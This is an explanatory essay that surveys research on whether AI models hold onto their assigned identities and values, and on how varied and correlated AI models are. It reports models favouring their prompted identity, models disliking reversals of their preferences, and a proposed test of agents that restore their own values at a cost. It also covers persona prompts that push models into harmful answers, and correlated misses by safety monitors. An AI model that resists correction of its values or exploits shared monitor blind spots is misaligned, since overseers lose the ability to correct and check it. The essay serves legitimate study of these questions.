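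A few of the ruthless characters adopted rules that protect others. In the shorter study, the ruthless group gained two such rules at each of the lower thresholds. They might have been responding to life in the desert, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was also trained to be helpful and harmless, and its trained character may have been showing through the role. Ng and colleagues note that they can't separate these explanations without running agents that have no assigned character. The effect was also small. In one run of the longer study, the ruthless group's list of boundaries grew by nine, but the number of its rules protecting other people grew by only one.

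### Whether the old description brings back the old agent

Restoring an agent's original self-description may not restore its original behaviour. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited one told it to be brief and decisive. Under the edited description, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store memories of these exchanges. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult tasks, such as deciding what to do about a suspicious payment.

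| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The agent retained 68% of the change, or (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), but anyone who read only its self-description would have thought it was back to normal.

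However, an agent whose notes record that its users like quick answers has a good reason to give quick answers, whatever its character. The test didn't include an agent that kept the original description throughout and met the same users, and such an agent might have become just as decisive.

In a second test, Tallam gave two other models ten tasks and measured how far the meaning of each answer was from that of the original agent's answer. Restoring the original description while keeping the memories left the answers about 80% as far away as they had been with both the edit and the memories. But the memories were a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit, so the restored agent's input differed from the original agent's only by including them. Tallam acknowledges that any change of context might have this effect, and the result seems to show nothing about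 whether the edit itself had a lasting effect.

An agent of this kind is in one respect much easier to restore fully to its earlier state than an uploaded person would be. The model keeps nothing between requests except what the files supply. Tallam points out that if somebody restores the description and also clears the memories, the model receives exactly the same input as before. The keeper of an OpenClaw agent therefore only has to overwrite a few files, and to store the originals where the agent can't edit them.

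### Asking a model whether it wants to switch

A simple way to test a model's attachment to an identity is to give it one, offer it others and ask how much it would like to switch to each. An independent researcher did this with five models in June 2026, adapting an earlier design, and posted the results on a discussion forum. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3.

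Each identity defined the model differently: as its weights, the present conversation, all the conversations it is having at once, a stable character, a line of successive versions, or a pattern of relationships and commitments. The researcher also wrote a self-contradictory version of each. For example, one described the model as a character that persists between conversations, and then as a character that does not last beyond the present reply.

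The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researcher made twelve sets of six identities, mixing normal and contradictory ones, and added to each set a minimal identity that said only that the model was an AI assistant.
2. One of the seven identities went into the system prompt.
3. The model then saw all seven under neutral labels and in random order, explained its reasoning and rated a switch to each from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral.
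4. Each of the seven took its turn in the prompt, and the researcher repeated every combination ten times with each model.

This came to 4,200 trials and 29,400 ratings. The contradictory versions have an obvious fault, so a model that simply favours the best description should give them low ratings wherever they appear, including in its own prompt.

On average, the models rated every normal identity above its contradictory version, though the two never appeared in the same set. But a contradictory identity did much better when it was the one in the prompt. Across 48 combinations of a contradictory identity in the prompt and a set of alternatives, the identity in the prompt ranked first in 36 and second in the other 12, averaged over the five models. The least popular text, a contradictory account of the model as its weights, averaged 3.7 from models given it as their own identity.

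The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 put their own contradictory identity first in every combination. A search found signs that GPT-4o had noticed contradictions in only 63 of 840 answers. Grok 4.3 was good at finding faults in the other identities, but in one answer it criticised two contradictory alternatives and described its own contradictory identity as free of contradictions.

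The other three models ranked their own contradictory identity first much less often, though they still rated it higher than when it was not their own. GPT-5.2 preferred the minimal identity. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but sometimes argued for keeping the identity anyway. It reasoned either that the contradictions honestly reflected uncertainty about its nature, or that the experimenter had planted them, so it could ignore those sentences and endorse the rest. It did not make similar excuses for contradictory identities offered as alternatives.

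These results seem to fit the argument from values. The same model tends to favour whichever identity its prompt gives it. But that identity came from a text the model had only just read, and the person who wrote the text could replace it without asking the model.

Uploads of one founder would share the founder's reluctance to change in certain ways. But a hundred copies of GPT-4o with a hundred different prompts might each prefer to keep the identity its prompt gave it, so whoever wrote the prompts would largely determine how varied the copies' declared identities were.

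The experiment has some weaknesses. The researcher gave no margins of error, ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and set GPT-5.2 to its lowest level of reasoning. The experiment also asked models to rate a switch to the identity they already had, which is odd because nothing would change. Some high ratings may only mean that the model recognised its own prompt among the options.

### Whether larger models object more

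The switching experiment changed how a model describes itself, whereas *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined changes in a model's preferences. The researchers showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B".

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its value fluctuates. The chance that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

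P = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the outcomes average 2 and 0.5 and both variances are 1, the number is about 1.06, and the model should pick outcome 1 about 86% of the time.

To measure how models value changes to their own preferences, Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which one of the model's preferences would later reverse. For example, a model that prefers property rights to the parrot would be offered a future in which it prefers the parrot. The severity of a reversal is how far apart the two outcomes are, which is 1.5 in this case. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the severity of the reversals and how much the model valued them. A low correlation means that the model particularly dislikes reversals of its strongest preferences.

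Larger models had lower scores. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models are less willing to accept substantial changes to their values, but add that this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

The score can't show how willing a model is to change, because a model that hated every reversal equally would score near zero, as would one that didn't mind any of them. The score may also fall as models get larger partly because their preferences become more consistent, as the same tests showed. A small model that answers almost at random would show little connection between severity and dislike, even if it did dislike more severe reversals more.

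Developers can change a model's preferences whether or not it objects. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, including on questions outside its training.

### How easily a conversation moves a model

Models that favour their present identity when offered a switch can still change a good deal when nobody mentions switching. In *Import AI 434*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a study of such changes by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Stanford. The researchers debated with models, tried to persuade them, or only gave them more to read. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok-4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from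 opposing positions.

These models seem to be very easily swayed by a different point of view. But a new conversation normally starts from the original prompt, so the change ends with the conversation unless a memory file or later training preserves the new belief.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied when three models depart from their trained character. The models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and examine them. The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive mind, and to answer 240 questions in each. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and averaged them for each role.

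The result is a map of the characters a model can play. It covers a tiny part of mind-space, but unlike Yudkowsky's map, it has a scale. The roles differ most along a direction that runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary assistant character is almost at the sober end. Lu and colleagues define the "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the assistant's average activations and the average for all the roles a model played fully.

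The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their assistant identity when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or wanted to discuss whether AI is aware of itself.

A model's position on the axis depends mostly on what someone has just said to it. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. "Drift" may therefore be a misleading word, because it suggests that each step carries a model further from where it began. A practical question about a spreadsheet might bring the model most of the way back, although in a real conversation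 each message also depends on those before it.

Deliberate attempts to change a model's character have much larger effects. When the system prompt told a model to play a character likely to go along with harmful requests, it gave a harmful answer 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without such a prompt. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards the assistant but "only loosely tethers them to it".

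They also found a way to tighten the tether, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 where it is. In the two models tested, applying the formula cut harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable overall.

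Training can also make a model steadier. Clark describes a Google DeepMind method that adds flattery, or a trick designed to get round the model's safety training, to a plain question and trains the model to answer as it would have without the addition. Developers therefore partly control how firmly a model holds to its character, so a model's stubbornness may be evidence only of how it was trained and not, as in a person, of what it cares about.

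### What the answers are evidence of

When a model says it would rather stay as it is, it may be expressing a preference. It may also be deferring to its prompt, repeating an answer it learned in training, or writing what a human character would say in its position.

Deference best explains the results for GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, because their favourite identity changed whenever the prompt did. It explains much less about GPT-5.2, whose favourite was the plain statement that it is an AI assistant. That choice looks more like a result of training, as does the ruthless desert agents' adoption of rules to protect others.

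Imitation is harder to test, since human writing affects everything a language model does. The map of characters gives it some support. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in a version of Gemma that had been trained on text but not yet trained as an assistant. Steering such a model towards the assistant made it describe itself more often as a therapist or consultant. The assistant seems to be built partly from helpful people in the training text, and people in books and online usually want to remain themselves. Imitation could also explain why the desert agents were so preoccupied with self-deception. After a hard time in the wilderness, they had to compare an old description of themselves with a new one, and characters in that position in human stories often confess that they have been lying to themselves.

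None of this rules out real preferences. People get many of their values from their upbringing, and the values are still theirs. If training made a model want to stay helpful in every situation, even when that meant giving something up, that would still be a preference. The stronger reason to doubt that these answers reflect real preferences is that they depend so much on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly. A model's answer about its own future values could depend on the wording in the same way.

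A model's behaviour can also differ from what it says. In the study that Clark describes, stated beliefs changed within two to four rounds, while behaviour went on changing for up to ten. Tallam's restored agent described itself as careful but had a decisive style. And a model gives up nothing by rating a switch at 1 out of 5, because it keeps its prompt whatever it answers.

A better test would give an agent control of its own soul file but make it give something up to undo a change. For example, a researcher could change the file and let the agent restore the old version only by giving up an hour it needs for its work. An agent that restores only whatever its latest prompt describes is probably deferring to the prompt. If an agent gives up the hour to restore the same values under many different prompts, including some that tell it to welcome the change, it is protecting those values much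 as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

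## How varied today's AI models are

A few developers supply the models behind most AI systems, and every copy of a model starts with the same weights. The diversity of this population depends on how much a model varies between runs and how much different developers' models differ from each other. Researchers have measured both, mostly by comparing what models write and which mistakes they make.

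### Answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

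In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

The 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired answers is too low a baseline for judging these figures, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less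 than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas directly. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. This may show a lack of imagination, or only that the models learned from people, who have made the same comparison since antiquity. Deciding between these explanations requires human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

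*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages with answers that volunteers had written for an existing dataset.

| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

By this measure, asking a second model instead of asking the first one again adds about half as much variety as asking different people would. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and the models were more alike in every language except Basque. Style may explain some of that gap, because the models' answers were about four times as long. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model's answers and people's, but Davey and colleagues don't report the same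 check for different models.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It looked at wrong answers because models can also agree by both being right. With four options, two models choosing a wrong answer at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong picked the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

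Some of this agreement would occur among people too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much this reduces the value of a second opinion. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. If N estimates all have the same error correlation r, averaging them cancels only as much error as averaging this many independent estimates:

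N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

Thirty estimates from different models are then worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty from a single model, where the errors correlated at 0.91, are worth 1.1. At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for people, thirty would be worth 4.4.

Studies disagree about whether the best models make similar mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. But *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites Goel and colleagues, who found, as Kim and colleagues did, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. How similar two developers' models are probably depends a good deal on the task.

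### Why preference training narrows a model

Developers first train a model to predict text, and then usually train it on people's judgments of which answers are better. In the standard method, the model earns a score r for each answer and pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best it can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(r/β)

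where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and 55% of raters prefer the river. The usual way of turning preferences into scores gives the river about 0.2 more. If β is 0.1, the trained model chooses the river 88% of the time, and if β is 0.05, 98% of the time. A slight majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the model.

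Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers and found that they often disagreed. Models that score answers matched human ratings less well on these pairs. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, in which models wrote less varied code than the code they had learned from, and models trained on human feedback wrote even less varied code. The effect can spread to people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites Padmakumar and He, who found that people who wrote with a feedback-tuned model produced less varied work as a group.

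Models aren't always least varied after preference training, though. The blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* tested versions of OLMo, an open model, from different points in its training. After training on example answers, two copies left to talk to each other exchanged only the same empty pleasantries. After preference training, they wrote programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Late in the next stage, reinforcement learning, four of five conversations shrank to serene fragments such as "Just being. Together." This is weak evidence, with only five conversations per version, but it suggests that the details of training matter.

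Users can recover some variety without retraining a model. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase diversity, but 81% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.7 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that people's ratings had never shown min-p to increase diversity. Changing the prompt worked better. When models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions in which the answers varied, by one statistical measure, rose from 44 to 120. Among answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so much of the new variety may have been in the wording.

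Jiang and colleagues think developers should also change the training, but they didn't test any such change, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Judging by the formula, one difficulty is that a larger β preserves more of the original variety, including more of the bad answers that the raters wanted to remove.

### Learning from other models' text

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Suppose one text in 1,000 expresses an unusual view, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts contains the view. In that case, the new model doesn't learn the view and can't pass it on, so the loss is an absorbing state, like the rigid minds discussed earlier.

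Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse. In their experiments, models trained on their predecessors' output lost the rare cases first, and after more generations their output had little in common with the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then showed that errors keep growing if each generation's text replaces the last, but stay below a fixed limit if the new text is added to the original human text.

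If developers keep the human text, a rare view stays in the training data but can still become rarer. For example, if they add nine times as much model-written text that never mentions the view, its share of the data falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Preference training could then remove it from the model's answers.

### What copies say to each other

The LessWrong commenter who expected stability thought that copies who talk mainly to each other would become static. Pairs of language models offer a rough test. In 2025 Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely and found that they tended towards what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is one that conversations settle into from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy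 to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests where the model had a particular task or role, so having nothing else to talk about wasn't the only cause.

Other models settle into different states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes later tests with 200 conversations per model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, and performativity for Opus 4.6, at about 46%. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that Claude Mythos Preview talked most about uncertainty, and that 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself.

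In the tests that included OLMo, two copies of GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and kept refining them. The tester forbade them to design systems and told them to talk like people, but by turn 22 they had built another branching decision system. Two copies of Grok ended in word salad. The opening can also affect where a conversation ends up. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) found that a conversation's content considerably influenced where DeepSeek V3 ended up.

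Ko and Geiping tested whether pairing a model with a different model would increase variety. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with another model. When models debated their own copies, the messages from all the pairs started out similar in meaning, then diverged as each model moved towards its own region of meaning. This also happened when nobody assigned the models a side.

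When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way.

The commenter seems to have been right that copies talking only to each other settle into a pattern. Talking to a different model, which the commenter thought would keep a mind changing, widened the range of what each model said but also made the two models more alike. If every model talked only to its own copies, the conversations might therefore be monotonous, but the differences between models might be preserved.

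Models can also become static in conversation without becoming more extreme. In Ko and Geiping's debates, models without assigned sides settled at their own levels of support for the topic and didn't keep pushing each other further. Unlike these models, an uploaded person would remember centuries of agreement.

Larger groups can also settle on shared positions. Ko and Geiping describe simulations by Cau and colleagues in which copies of one model argued over many rounds and came to agree, partly through fallacious arguments. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models and had each pair try to choose the same name for something. The whole group came to use one name, and it could favour a particular name even if individual models had shown no preference when tested alone. A committed minority could later overturn the convention.

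### From outputs to dispositions

Suppose ten models each receive the same dangerous request many times. In one population, every model refuses half the time. In another, five models always refuse and five never do. Half the answers are refusals in both cases, but the first population has one disposition and the second has two. A researcher can tell the two populations apart only by asking each model repeatedly.

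Davey and colleagues asked each model repeatedly and found that a model's answers resembled each other more than they resembled another model's. So models have lasting differences in how they write. This doesn't show whether they also differ in what they value, because two people with opposite politics might both compare time to a river. Similarly, in Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok's messages became similar to its partners' while its stance stayed far from theirs.

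Varied text can also come from a single disposition, since a model that chooses its words at random will produce many different stories. Copies of one model may have different dispositions while their prompts differ.

The dispositions that matter most for safety may rarely appear in a model's answers. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests has only a 0.5% chance of doing it in 50 answers, so it would almost always look safe in a study of this size. Similar outputs are good evidence of what readers will see, but much weaker evidence of what the models would do in a rare, high-stakes situation.

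### When variety makes AI safer

Similar models fail on the same questions more often than their average similarity suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions. The average error correlation between pairs implies that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.11% of questions. They were all wrong on 3.3%, thirty times as many.

When models share judgments, the same person can also be rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

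Developers increasingly use models to check other models, and a checker can't catch a mistake it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it shares the error. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own developer.

A weaker but different judge can be more useful. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of frontier judges from different developers correlated at 0.42, but those of a frontier judge and an open-weight judge correlated at only 0.07. Suppose a frontier monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. The share that a second monitor misses too is

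p₁p₂ + r √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' miss rates and r is the correlation between their errors.

| Second monitor | It misses | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally good | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Another frontier model | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Open-weight model | 20% | 0.07 | 2.8% |

The open-weight monitor misses twice as often but is still the better second monitor, provided that it doesn't raise too many false alarms. The miss rates are invented, and the correlations come from a different task, judging which of two answers is better, so the correlations might be different for monitors that watch for sabotage.

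Variety can also increase risk. Suppose each of 100 models has a 1% chance of being dangerous in a way that nobody has detected. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are dangerous. If they are independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The expected number of dangerous models is one in both cases. The varied population is much worse if a single model could cause a catastrophe alone. The copies are worse if that model would need most of the others to help or not intervene, because 51 independent designs would almost never all be dangerous at once.

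A varied population also takes more testing. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. Those 300 trials may be enough for 100 copies of one model used in the same way, but 100 different designs would need about 30,000.

A developer could therefore use a few well-tested models for the work and a more varied set to monitor them. An unusual monitor that can only raise an alarm may miss a problem or waste somebody's time, but an unusual model doing the work can cause harm directly if it has access to important systems.
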